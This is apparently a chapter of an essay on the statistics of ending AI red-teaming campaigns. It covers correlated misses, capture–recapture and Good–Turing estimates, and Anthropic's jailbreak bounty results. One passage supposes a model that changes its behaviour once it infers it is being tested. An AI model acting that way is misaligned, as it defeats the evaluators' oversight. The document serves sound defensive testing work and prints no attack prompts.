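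Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s. Some critical systems run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and accept the majority's answer. Their designers hoped the versions would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) prove in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that this happens only if every input is equally likely to make a randomly chosen version fail. If some inputs are harder than others, the versions tend to fail on the same ones, even if the teams worked separately.

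Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, apply the same reasoning to people looking for faults in a single program, which is closer to red-teaming. Let θᵢ be the probability that a group misses failure type i. Two groups that use the same method separately both miss it with probability θᵢ². Averaged over all the types,

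P(both miss) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every type is equally hard to find. Otherwise, two groups miss the same types more often than they would if their misses were independent.

Suppose a model has 100 failure types and each group finds half of them on average. If all the types are equally hard to find, two groups together miss 25. But suppose each group has a 90 percent chance of finding each of 50 easy types and a 10 percent chance of finding each of 50 hard ones. Each group still finds half on average, but the two together miss 41, made up of 0.5 easy types and 40.5 hard ones. If one group has missed a type, the chance that the other has missed it too is 82 percent, compared with 50 percent when all the types are equally hard.

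| Groups | Types missed if all are equally hard | Types missed if half are easy and half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 41 |
| 4 | 6 | 33 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 22 |

If all types were equally hard to find, four groups would leave about six unfound. With the mixture of easy and hard types, it would take 20 groups to leave that few.

Some software vulnerabilities are much harder for AI models to find than others. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small or inexpensive models on the source code of eight real projects containing 95 known vulnerabilities. Each model prepared a short briefing on the code, then scanned it four times. Each found between 38 and 65 of the vulnerabilities. If the models' misses had been independent and every vulnerability equally hard to find, the expected number found by all ten models would be about 0.2, and the expected number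 missed by all ten about 0.03. In fact, all ten found 21 and all ten missed 11. Nine of the 11 were in code written in C, while 18 of the 21 were in JavaScript or PHP.

### When the groups use different methods

What is hard for one method may be easy for another. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that deliberately work in different ways, which they called forced diversity. For two groups with methods A and B, the chance that both miss a randomly chosen type is

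P(both miss) = (mean of θ for A) × (mean of θ for B) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the same types tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if the types that are hard for A are easy for B. When it is negative, the groups together miss fewer types than independent groups would. In the example, suppose each group has a 90 percent chance of finding each type that the other has only a 10 percent chance of finding. Together they miss 9 types instead of 41, though neither group finds more on its own than before.

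Littlewood and colleagues tested how far two groups miss the same faults, using data from an experiment on railway signalling software. Psychologists trained some students to check code by reading it and others to test it by running it, then gave both groups two programs with eight planted faults each. The results cover 27 checkers and 36 testers. On average, a checker missed 43 percent of the faults and a tester 48 percent, but the two groups often missed different ones. For example, 94 percent of testers missed one fault that only 15 percent of checkers missed.

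Littlewood and colleagues used these rates to calculate what share of the faults a pair of people would miss. Two checkers would miss 24.4 percent and two testers 30.6 percent, but one of each would miss only 18.9 percent. If checkers and testers missed faults independently, a mixed pair would be expected to miss slightly more, 20.6 percent. Mixed pairs beat the independent rate in only one of the two programs. In the other, checkers and testers tended slightly to miss the same faults, but a mixed pair still missed fewer than two people using the same method.

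Littlewood and colleagues also prove that if a laboratory has no reason to prefer one method over another, it should spread its effort over them as evenly as possible. The laboratory must also have no reason to prefer using one method twice over using another twice, and so on for more uses, which is hard to judge for red-teaming. A method may find many failure types but miss the ones that attackers are most likely to use. For the equivalent problem in software, Littlewood and colleagues repeat the analysis with each fault weighted by how often it makes the program fail. A laboratory could weight failure types by severity in the same way.

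### Estimating the total from the overlap

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. This method is called capture–recapture. Researchers brought it to software inspection in 1992 to estimate how many faults the inspectors had not found, according to Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. If one group finds n₁ failure types, another finds n₂, and m types are on both lists, the estimated total is

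N = n₁n₂/m

The estimate assumes that the first group found the same share of the second group's types as of all the types that exist. That is true on average if the groups' misses are independent, but the formula can go badly wrong if they aren't. Here are the results for the three pairs of groups in the examples above, each of which faces 100 failure types:

| | All types equally hard | Same types hard for both | One group's hard types easy for the other |
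|---|---|---|---|
| Types each group finds | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Types on both lists | 25 | 41 | 9 |
| Different types found | 75 | 59 | 91 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 61 | 278 |
| Estimated coverage | 75% | 97% | 33% |
| True coverage | 75% | 59% | 91% |

When both groups find the same types hard, their lists are nearly identical, so the laboratory concludes that almost nothing is left. This pair's estimated coverage is 97 percent, but it has found only 59 percent. The pair whose methods complement each other has found 91 percent, but its estimated coverage is only 33 percent. A laboratory that relied on these estimates would stop the pair that has found less.

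In software inspection, the estimate of remaining faults is usually too low. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) attributes this to assumptions that real inspections do not fully meet, and proposes correcting the estimate with a factor based on experience. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) compared several versions of the method on data from actual inspections. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the underestimates were substantial.

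One reason that more groups help is that they can reveal the uneven difficulty. In the example with easy and hard types, four groups using the same method would all find about 33 of the types. Exactly three groups would find another 15, exactly two would find 5, and only one would find 15. If every type were equally hard, there couldn't be so few in the middle and so many at both ends. A laboratory that saw this pattern would know not to trust the simple formula. With two groups it has only the two totals and the overlap, which can't show whether difficulty varies. (Other estimators rely on how many types have turned up only once or twice.)

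### A blind spot that every group shares

Even four groups can't reveal a failure type that none of their methods could ever find. In the race between groups, 230 team-days without a find lowered the remaining belief from 50 percent to 1 only because every jailbreak was within the groups' reach. Suppose instead that if a jailbreak exists, there is a probability b that it is beyond all of them. By Bayes' rule, the remaining belief after A team-days is

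p = p₀q / (p₀q + 1 − p₀), where q = b + (1 − b)e^(−λA)

Here q is the chance that the groups find nothing even though a jailbreak exists. If b is one fifth and the other numbers are unchanged, the belief that a jailbreak exists is still 17 percent after 230 team-days without a find, instead of 1 percent. More searching by the same groups can never lower it below 16.7 percent. To reach 1 percent, the laboratory would need groups whose methods could find about 99 percent of the jailbreaks that might exist.

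The starting belief matters even more with a blind spot than without one. A group that starts at 90 percent can never get below 64 percent with the same blind spot.

Nobody knows the value of b for red-teaming, but *HoF-Bench* gives a rough idea for another kind of search. Simecek and colleagues also ran all the scans without the briefing, which makes 80 passes over each vulnerability, and ten of the 95 were still unfound. If the blind spot were about a tenth, the belief in the example would be at least 9 percent. The figure for AI scanners could be higher, because the benchmark contains only vulnerabilities that an AI system had already found. Stronger models would probably miss fewer.

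The same calculation can show when to bring in a different group. With the earlier figures of $5 million in avoided harm and a cost of $1,000 per team-day, another day from the existing groups is worth only about $670 after 230 team-days without a find, because they have probably already found whatever their methods can find. If a new group's method could find half of the jailbreaks in the blind spot, at the usual rate of one per 50 days, its first day would be worth about $8,300. The existing groups should then stop, and the campaign should continue with the new group. This conclusion is inferred from invented numbers, and the hard part in practice is knowing whether the new group's method can find jailbreaks that the existing groups can't.

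The model under test could also cause groups to miss the same failures. Kaur considers a model that behaves differently once it infers that somebody is testing it. If every test result depends on that one change in behaviour, the results together can't provide more information than the change does, so ten groups that the model recognises as testers may provide little more evidence than one. The laboratory would then need a group whose attempts looked like ordinary use, not just people with different skills.

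### What makes groups alike

The difficulty model doesn't explain why some failure types are hard for everyone. One cause is the briefing, which the laboratory controls. In Feffer and colleagues' 2026 simulations, naming a different area of harm in the instructions typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, almost as much as switching the target model did (1.31).

More detailed instructions could also steer the attacker toward areas that were better defended. Against the most heavily guarded of the five targets, 13.9 percent of attacks succeeded when the instructions named only physical harm in general, compared with about 5 percent when they named a particular kind of physical harm. For psychological harm, however, the most detailed instructions worked best across all five targets.

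Attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions gave examples of harm and 14.4 percent when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1 percent) than when they didn't (18.7 percent). These two comparisons are weaker evidence because the examples and definitions came with particular sets of original instructions, which also differed in other ways.

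Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms that its instructions never asked testers to look for. If several groups share a briefing that leaves out an area, the types of failure there probably become hard for every group to find, and the groups' empty lists seem to confirm one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise says that a red team's members and instructions can strongly influence which risks it covers.

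Sharing results during a campaign can also make groups alike. Nakajima (2026), in *The Shared Discovery Paradox*, imagines eight searchers looking for a prize in one of sixteen boxes. Each searcher gets a separate clue, which names the right box with a probability of 20 percent, and can open one box. The chance that somebody finds the prize depends on how they use the clues:

| What the searchers do | Chance that somebody finds the prize |
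|---|---|
| Each follows their own clue | 83% |
| They pool the clues and all open the likeliest box | 38% |
| They ignore the clues and open eight different boxes | 50% |
| They pool the clues and open the eight likeliest boxes | 86% |

Pooling the clues raises each searcher's chance of picking the right box from 20 to 38 percent. But if all eight then open the same box, seven of them add nothing, and they would do better to ignore the clues and each open a different box.

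Real groups can try more than one thing, so a bad first choice does them less harm. By Nakajima's figures, eight searchers who all work down the same ranked list, opening one box per round, need seven rounds to match what they would have achieved in one round by following their own clues. A laboratory that sends every group the most promising lead each morning could waste many team-days this way, although a jailbreak lead, unlike a box, often needs several people's work.

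The clues may also be less independent than they look. Nakajima proves that assigning searchers to different boxes becomes more valuable as more of them copy their clues from the same source. If all eight clues are copies of one, searchers who follow them all open the same box and find the prize 20 percent of the time. If they open that box and seven others, the chance rises to 57 percent. Red-teaming groups that have all read the same paper on jailbreaks may be close to this case, even if they seem to have reached their ideas separately.

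The reward also affects where people look. When Nakajima's searchers pool their clues, choose their own boxes and split the prize equally, they succeed 60 percent of the time, less often than if each followed their own clue. This is a reason for caution about the hidden, shared prize that Halac and colleagues recommend, because their contestants decide only how long to search, whereas red-teaming groups also decide where. Nakajima finds that searchers have a reason to spread out if each is paid only when they alone open the right box. A red-teaming group would probably resent losing its payment because another group found the same jailbreak, and the laboratory would have fewer repeat finds to use in estimating how many jailbreaks remain.

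### What repetition and diversity add

Nobody seems to have published data on how much different red teams' jailbreaks of the same model overlap. The closest evidence on human testers comes from a study of an ordinary computer network. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked ten security professionals to look for vulnerabilities in a university network of about 8,000 machines. Each received $2,000 and agreed to work for at least ten hours.

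The professionals found 49 different valid vulnerabilities in total and between 3 and 13 each, so the best individual found about a quarter of the total. Most of them found the same two, but usually only one or two people found each of the others. Lin and colleagues attribute the spread both to people's different approaches and to the size of the network. With so little overlap, an eleventh professional would probably have found something new, and the ten people, working ten hours each, almost certainly missed many vulnerabilities.

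A chatbot may give attackers fewer places to look than a network of 8,000 machines, so red teams' findings could overlap more. The study also can't separate the benefit of having different people from the benefit of spending ten times as many hours. Separating the two would require comparing ten people with one person who repeated the test ten times without remembering earlier attempts.

AI testers make that comparison possible. In *HoF-Bench*, repetition alone helped a lot: four passes by the same model found about 12 to 20 more vulnerabilities than one pass. Using different models helped slightly more. One pass by each of the four leading models found a combined 68 vulnerabilities on average, compared with 65 for four passes by the best model. Using different models also saved money. Twelve passes split among three inexpensive models found 70 vulnerabilities for $66, while the best model's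 four passes cost $128.

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran each of 24 AI configurations twice on the same search for software vulnerabilities. A model's two runs shared between 35 and 83 percent of everything either run found. Together, the configurations found 265 separate security flaws, while the best one found 160 in its two runs. Each of 38 flaws was found by only one model. The gap between 160 and 265 overstates the value of diversity, though, because the best configuration had only two runs and the full set had 48.

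How much repeated runs help depends on the software that controls the model as well as on the model. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, tested AI systems on three deliberately vulnerable applications with 108 known flaws. No system found all of them in one run. Combining three runs nearly doubled the share of flaws one system found, but another system using the same Claude model gained much less. Its extra runs also produced so many false reports that its score for reliable findings fell below the average for its single runs. A laboratory that repeats a test prone to false reports therefore has to budget for people to check the results.

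A varied search doesn't necessarily find more, either. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four older AI models 100 times each against the same three vulnerable services. GPT-4o-mini followed 98 different sequences of steps in its 100 runs but broke into all three services in 56 of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used 48 sequences and succeeded 85 times. A laboratory choosing a group for its diversity should therefore look at which failures that group finds and others miss, since unusual methods may be worse.

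Testers can also miss the same failures because they all give up early. In Erdem's experiment, a version of the Qwen model marked the job finished too soon in 52 of 100 runs. In Lin and colleagues' study, one AI agent stopped in under 20 minutes, while the professionals kept reporting vulnerabilities throughout their allotted time. Several copies of such an agent would tend to miss failures that take hours to find, so a laboratory should not count each copy's decision to stop as separate evidence that the search is complete.

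*Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, finds clear evidence that using several different versions of a program makes a system more reliable, but no agreement on how much. Diversity also helps in searching for failures, but again by an uncertain amount. In the railway experiment, replacing one of two checkers with a tester would reduce the share of missed faults by about 23 percent. In *HoF-Bench*, replacing repeated passes by the best model with one pass from each of four models reduced the number of missed vulnerabilities by only 10 percent. The models in that study all used the same software and followed the same procedure, whereas the railway checkers and testers did different jobs. Two studies from such different fields can't settle the matter, but they suggest that a laboratory would gain more from a group that works differently than from one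 that does the same work with a different model.

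## Estimating what remains unfound

Before paying for a different group, a laboratory will want to know how much its present groups have missed. The log of successful attacks gives some evidence, mostly through the failure types that appear only once or twice. If many types have turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up at all, but few are probably left if nearly every type has turned up many times.

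### Counting the rare finds

Suppose four groups have logged 200 successful attacks belonging to 45 failure types. Eighteen types appear once and nine appear twice. If f₁ is the number of types seen once and n is the number of successful attacks, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is

f₁/n = 18/200 = 9 percent

If 18 of the 200 attacks in the log are of types that appear only once, the next successful attack has about a 9 percent chance of being a new type. This is the chance that an attack picked at random from the log is of a type not found among the other 199.

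Alan Turing devised the estimate while working on the Enigma code, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good later forgot the details. For n attacks, the estimate is on average too high by at most 1/n, which is half a percentage point for the 200 attacks here. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes a search for estimators with less bias and smaller squared errors, but the bias is a minor problem at this sample size.

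The number of unseen types needs a different formula. The statistician Anne Chao showed that it is at least about f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of types seen twice. For this log,

18²/(2 × 9) = 18

The model therefore has at least 63 types, and the groups have missed at least 18 of them, or 29 percent.

The proof is short. Let pᵢ be the share of successful attacks that belong to type i. The expected numbers of types seen zero times, once and twice are

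F₀ = Σ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

F₁ = n Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

F₂ = ½n(n − 1) Σ pᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻²

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (F₁/n)² is at most F₀ × 2F₂/(n(n − 1)), and rearranging gives

F₀ ≥ ((n − 1)/n) × F₁²/(2F₂)

The factor (n − 1)/n hardly matters with 200 attacks. The bound is close to the true number when the rare types are about equally common, and too low when some are much rarer than others.

The 9 percent and the 29 percent are compatible because the 18 unseen types are rare. Together they account for about 9 percent of successes, or half a percent each on average. A laboratory that reported only the missing mass would make its coverage look much better than it is.

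The log can also give a rough idea of what more searching would find. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, which brought these methods from ecology to software testing, gives a formula for the number of new types in the next m successes. With f₀ as the estimated number of unseen types, it is

f₀[1 − (1 − f₁/(nf₀ + f₁))ᵐ]

Another 200 successful attacks would find about 11 of the 18 types. Raising estimated coverage to 95 percent would take about 350, though ecologists usually advise against forecasting beyond twice the original sample.

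All of this assumes that successful attacks are independent draws and that each type's share stays the same. A group that breaks the model once and submits thirty variations of the attack violates the first assumption. Suppose half the attacks in the log are near-copies of earlier ones. Removing them leaves 100 attacks and at least 18 types seen once, which raises the estimated missing mass from 9 percent to at least 18 percent.

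With several groups, it is probably better to count team-days than attacks, so that thirty variations of one type submitted by a team on the same day count only once. Böhme describes a version of Chao's formula for samples that can each contain several types. It uses the number of types that appear in exactly one sample and the number that appear in exactly two. If 20 of the 45 types appeared on one team-day and 8 appeared on two, the estimate would be 20²/(2 × 8), or 25 unseen types. Like the capture–recapture estimates for pairs of groups, this estimate is still misleading if the same types are hard for all the groups to find.

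### One log under two rules

Suppose the most severe attack in this log scored 8, the latest scored 4, and the drawdown limit is 3. The gap of 4 exceeds the limit, so the groups should stop under the drawdown rule, even though more than a quarter of the failure types remain unfound.

The opposite can happen too. In the second log below, the groups have seen almost every type repeatedly, but their latest attack is nearly as severe as the most severe one they have found.

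| | First log | Second log |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 200 | 200 |
| Types found | 45 | 45 |
| Types seen once | 18 | 1 |
| Types seen twice | 9 | 4 |
| Estimated missing mass | 9% | 0.5% |
| Estimated unseen types | at least 18 | about 0 |
| Best and latest severity | 8 and 4 | 8 and 7 |
| Drawdown rule with a limit of 3 | stop | continue |

The drawdown rule uses the order and severity of the finds but not their types, which are all that Good–Turing and Chao's formula use. Moving the attack of severity 8 to the end of the first log would reduce the drawdown from 4 to zero but leave the missing mass at 9 percent. The drawdown rule therefore can't test coverage, whatever limit is chosen.

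Continuing to search in the case of the second log may still be reasonable if the laboratory wants to know the worst failure, because a new attack of a known type could be more severe than any before it. If the laboratory wants a list of things to repair, the groups have almost certainly found everything their methods can add to it.

A laboratory that cares mainly about severe failures can apply the Good–Turing estimate to those alone. If three of the 18 types seen once scored 7 or more for severity, the next success has about a 1.5 percent chance of being a new type that severe. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) propose a more general version that weights each type by the harm it would do.

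They also extend the missing mass to include types seen fewer than some chosen number of times. This could help with repairs, because engineers with only one example can't easily tell whether they have blocked a failure type or just one prompt. The estimated probability that the next success belongs to a type seen exactly once is 2f₂/n, which is also 9 percent in the first log. Adding the missing mass gives an estimated 18 percent chance that the next success belongs to a type with at most one example.

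Pal and colleagues tried their measure on data from wearable sensors and on 275 hospital admissions, not on red-teaming. In both datasets, about 95 percent of the probability belonged to states seen fewer than five times. That figure depends on how finely they divided the states, just as a red team's missing mass depends on how it groups the jailbreaks it finds.

### How uncertain the estimates are

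For the missing mass, Chang and colleagues compare several 95 percent confidence intervals. The simplest uses a normal approximation:

f₁/n ± 1.96√(f₁ + 2f₂)/n

For the first log, this gives 9 percent, plus or minus 5.9 points. A Poisson interval, which suits logs with very few rare types, runs from about 5.3 to 14.2 percent.

Other intervals come with a guarantee that holds however common or rare the types are. One follows from results that David McAllester and Luis Ortiz published in 2003. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no larger than

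1/n + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/n)

For 200 attacks and 95 percent confidence, this is 36 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take roughly 10,000 independent successes. An automated attacker might produce that many, but they would hardly be independent.

| Method | 95% interval for the missing mass in the first log |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 3% to 15% |
| Poisson approximation | 5% to 14% |
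| McAllester and Ortiz's guarantee | 0% to 45% |
| Favaro and Naulet's guarantee (2024) | 0% to 100% |

The last interval is uninformative for a log of this size. Chang and colleagues drew 5,000 samples from each of several distributions and found that intervals with guarantees were much wider than necessary. They recommend the Poisson approximation when √(f₁ + 2f₂) is below 2 and the normal approximation otherwise. The value for the first log is 6, so a laboratory would use the normal approximation and report 3 to 15 percent.

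Chao's estimate is even less certain. If six types had been seen twice instead of nine, it would be 27 unseen types, and if twelve had, it would be 13.5. The interval ecologists usually report with it runs from about 6 to 55 here. That interval covers only sampling error, so it can't correct for very rare types that don't appear in the log.

Small logs are nearly useless for estimating missing mass. For the twelve-day log used earlier to compare the three goals, the estimate is 33 percent, plus or minus 40 percentage points.

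Checking the log repeatedly causes another problem, because these intervals are meant for a team that fixes the number of attacks in advance. A team that recalculates every evening and stops the first time the estimate is low enough will tend to stop after a chance run of repeats. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an estimator for unseen failure types that stays valid when testers decide as they go. A cruder remedy is to divide the permitted error among the planned checks. With ten checks, each needs a 99.5 percent interval, which widens the margin in the first log from 5.9 to 8.4 points.

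### When nobody has found anything

With no successes there are no types to count, but the number of failed attempts still limits how often the model can be failing. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 independent failed attempts, the success rate is at most about 1 percent. Kaur calculates a bound of 0.57 percent for 520 prompts and 0.14 percent for 2,100. At a success rate of 0.14 percent, an attacker who can send a million prompts could expect about 1,400 successes.

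Test prompts are rarely independent, because testers often write many versions of the same request. The usual correction divides the number of attempts, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each request and ρ is the correlation between their results. If 300 attempts consist of thirty requests in ten versions each, with a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 158 independent attempts, and the bound rises from 1 percent to about 1.9 percent. Kaur considers this correction rough and recommends modeling the correlation directly.

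Adaptive red-teaming weakens the bound much further if, as Kaur argues, each campaign counts as a single trial. If four groups run fully independent campaigns and all fail, the upper bound on the chance that another campaign like theirs would succeed is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53 percent, even if the groups sent thousands of prompts. However, a failed campaign is stronger evidence of safety if such campaigns usually break unsafe models.

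A reader can't calculate these bounds without knowing what the testers counted. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model, which reports harmful responses on four of 328 prompts. That gives a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the rate per prompt. But testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones among the 1,640, so the rate per response, which is closer to what a user would experience, is unknown. In nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

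A team may learn more from failed attacks if it sorts them by how the model behaved. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that when testers have found no error, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of seeing a new kind of behaviour is also an upper estimate of the chance that the next input exposes an error, because an error would be a new kind of behaviour. Suppose 1,000 failed attacks produced forty kinds of reply, six of which appeared only once. The next attack then has about a 0.6 percent chance of producing a new kind of reply, which might or might not be a jailbreak. This estimate is looser than the 0.3 percent from the simple bound, but it would alert the team if the model were still behaving in new ways.

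### Forecasting many attempts from a few

Attackers can often repeat an attack far more times than testers did. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how many requests would produce a harmful answer at least once in 1,000 attempts, using data from 100 attempts per request.

The obvious method takes each request's observed success rate and calculates the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. This underestimates the risk from requests that never succeeded in testing, because it assumes they never will. A request with a true success rate of 0.2 percent has an 82 percent chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, but an 86 percent chance of producing at least one in 1,000.

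Feng and colleagues instead assume that success rates vary across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They estimate its shape from all the requests together, including those with no successes. If A(n) is the share of requests broken within n attempts, their forecast for N attempts is

A(N) = 1 − (1 − A(n)) × (n/N)^α

where α describes how many requests have success rates near zero. A small α means that many do, so the unbroken share shrinks slowly. For example, if 60 percent of requests break within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84 percent. Halving the unbroken share would always take about 5.7 times as many attempts.

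The researchers tested the forecasts on 159 harmful requests, using three attack methods, two older models and two automated judges. Their method's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. In one case where the true share was 92.6 percent, their method predicted 89.4 percent and the obvious method predicted 77.2. An attack that worked better on a single try could also do worse over repeated attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one attack started behind another and overtook it by the fifteenth attempt.

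This helps measure effort and choose how many repeats to include in a test. But α can differ for each combination of attack method, model, judge and set of requests. The forecast covers an attacker who does the same thing ten times as often, but it doesn't estimate how many failure types nobody has tried.

### What software testers learned about stopping

Software testers have more experience with these estimates, because they can run a search for weeks and compare its results with earlier forecasts. They use fuzzers, programs that generate huge numbers of inputs to try to crash other software. Böhme treats each input as a caught animal and each distinct path through the software as a species.

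Böhme's main example is a week-long search of an image-processing library with a fuzzer called AFL. At twelve hours, AFL had last found a new path 18 minutes earlier. At twenty-four hours, it had found one 31 seconds earlier. Someone watching the time since the last find would have been more inclined to stop at twelve hours, although the search was estimated to be more complete at twenty-four. At twelve hours, AFL had seen 447 paths exactly once in 63.6 million inputs, and estimated coverage was 78 percent. At twenty-four hours, it had seen 95 paths exactly once in 124.8 million inputs, and estimated coverage was 98 percent. A red team that stops because it found little in the past week is relying on much the same signal as the time since the last find.

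AFL has an optional rule that stops the search when a full cycle finds no new path, provided it has completed at least 100 cycles. In experiments on six programs, this rule would have stopped the search of the encryption library OpenSSL after six hours, but continuing to hour 48 uncovered more than 300 further paths. For the video software FFmpeg, the rule would have let the search continue past hour 48, although the next two days produced only about a dozen more paths. Böhme proposes treating a search as incomplete below 95 percent estimated coverage and as nearly complete from 98 percent. Between 95 and 98 percent, the decision depends on other considerations.

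Later researchers have tried other signals. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) describes a rule that stops testing when coverage of the code most likely to contain vulnerabilities levels off. *Raise or Check?* (2026) predicts which days' changes to a program are risky and schedules extra testing for them. Its data cover 15 projects and 968 vulnerability reports. In simulations, the best strategy needed about 92 extra testing sessions per vulnerability, fewer than strategies that ignored the predictions. A laboratory that keeps updating its safeguards might reopen a campaign after a risky change instead of looking for one final stopping date.

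The estimates are least accurate when the search adapts to what it finds. AFL keeps any input that reaches new code and builds later inputs from it, so a lucky find can suddenly open up a whole region of code. In one run on the image library, the number of paths seemed to level off at about 2,000, then jumped to about 2,500 after some 65 hours. Until the jump, the estimate of the total was too low and coverage looked nearly complete. Böhme found that this bias faded as the search went on, but AFL had generated hundreds of millions of inputs by then. Red-teamers also build on what worked, and a campaign with 200 successes may end long before the bias fades.

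Adaptive attackers can also start to use less varied prompts. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), three runs of an automated attacker lost 37 to 39 percent of their prompt variety by the twelfth round, while their success rate stayed above its starting level. Changes in prompt length explain part of the decline, but the cause remains uncertain because there was no comparison group. Such an attacker could make a log look complete because its later successes would mostly repeat known types. The missing mass would then fall even if the rest of the model remained as unexplored as before.

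*CART* (2026) describes an automated system that starts broadly and varies its later attempts to avoid such repetition. The paper still warns that its results don't estimate failure rates in real deployment. A laboratory could also reserve a fixed share of attempts, perhaps a fifth, for a random plan made before the campaign and never adjusted. It would calculate the missing mass from those attempts alone, and the red-teamers could adapt all the others freely. Nobody seems to have tried this on a language model, and the reserved attempts might produce too few successes to be useful.

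### Attackers who search elsewhere

The most serious objection to these estimates is that attackers don't choose attacks from the testers' distribution. A missing mass of 9 percent means 9 percent of further successes by these testers would be new. For an attacker who specialises in something the testers rarely tried, the figure could be much higher, even 100 percent.

Kaur makes the same argument about clean results. However many test prompts a model passes, all its failures could lie in a region that testers almost never sample but where users' prompts nearly always fall. The test therefore places no limit on the failure rate in use without some assumption that connects test prompts to real ones. Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. By one measure, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real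 queries. But those queries came mostly from ordinary users, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to use instead.

The objection can be partly answered, because Chao's formula estimates how many types exist, and that number doesn't depend on who is searching. If the first log supports the claim that at least 18 types remain, the claim holds for every attacker, though some attackers are more likely than others to find those types.

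Assuming a limit on how far attackers differ from testers also gives an upper bound on the missing mass. Suppose attackers use no failure type more than k times as often as the testers do. Adding up the unseen types, the attackers' chance of using one is then at most k times the testers' missing mass. For the first log, this bound is 18 percent if k is 2 and 45 percent if k is 5, and it is no longer useful once k exceeds about 11. Nobody knows k for real attackers, and it is infinite for any type that the testers could never find.

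It would be better to sample actual users. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) apply f₁/n to users' reports to estimate the chance that the next user meets a defect nobody has reported, without separate data on how people use the program. They stress that the reports must record actual encounters, since a list with one entry per bug can't show how common each bug is. For jailbreaks, the nearest equivalent would be successful attacks in a laboratory's own traffic, or reports from a bounty programme that keeps duplicates.

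The "upper bound" in the paper's title holds only on average. In its simulation with 20 equally common defects and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1 percent and the true figure 7.7 percent, but the estimate was too low in 43 percent of samples. A cautious laboratory should instead use the upper end of a confidence interval.

The estimate also applies only to the current software. This limitation matters more for jailbreaks than for ordinary bugs because attackers, unlike ordinary users, will look for another flaw when one is fixed. After engineers fix the 45 known types, the attackers who relied on them will turn to the remaining types, which could soon grow from 9 percent of successes to all of them.

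Because these estimates can be too low for so many reasons, they are more useful for deciding to continue a campaign than for deciding to end it. If 18 types of jailbreak have appeared only once, the groups have good reason to expect more. If no type has appeared only once, the groups may have found everything, or they may all have searched for the same kinds of jailbreak and missed others.

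## What was found after campaigns had ended

One way to check an estimate of what remains unfound is to see what other people find later. That requires knowing who searched, for how long and why they stopped, and developers rarely publish all of this. Anthropic has published much of it for two sets of safeguards, and the research nonprofit FAR.AI has done the same for a comparison of several companies' models.

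### Anthropic's bounty and public demonstration

*Constitutional Classifiers* describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a model's incoming requests and its replies and block those that look dangerous. In the first test, they guarded a Claude model against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 people who applied to attack this prototype. It offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one in two months. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week, and somebody succeeded.

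| | Bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours of searching | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Feedback | Usually one retry per report | Automated grading during the attack |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

The hours are rough. For the bounty, Anthropic's 90 percent interval runs from about 3,200 to 7,400.

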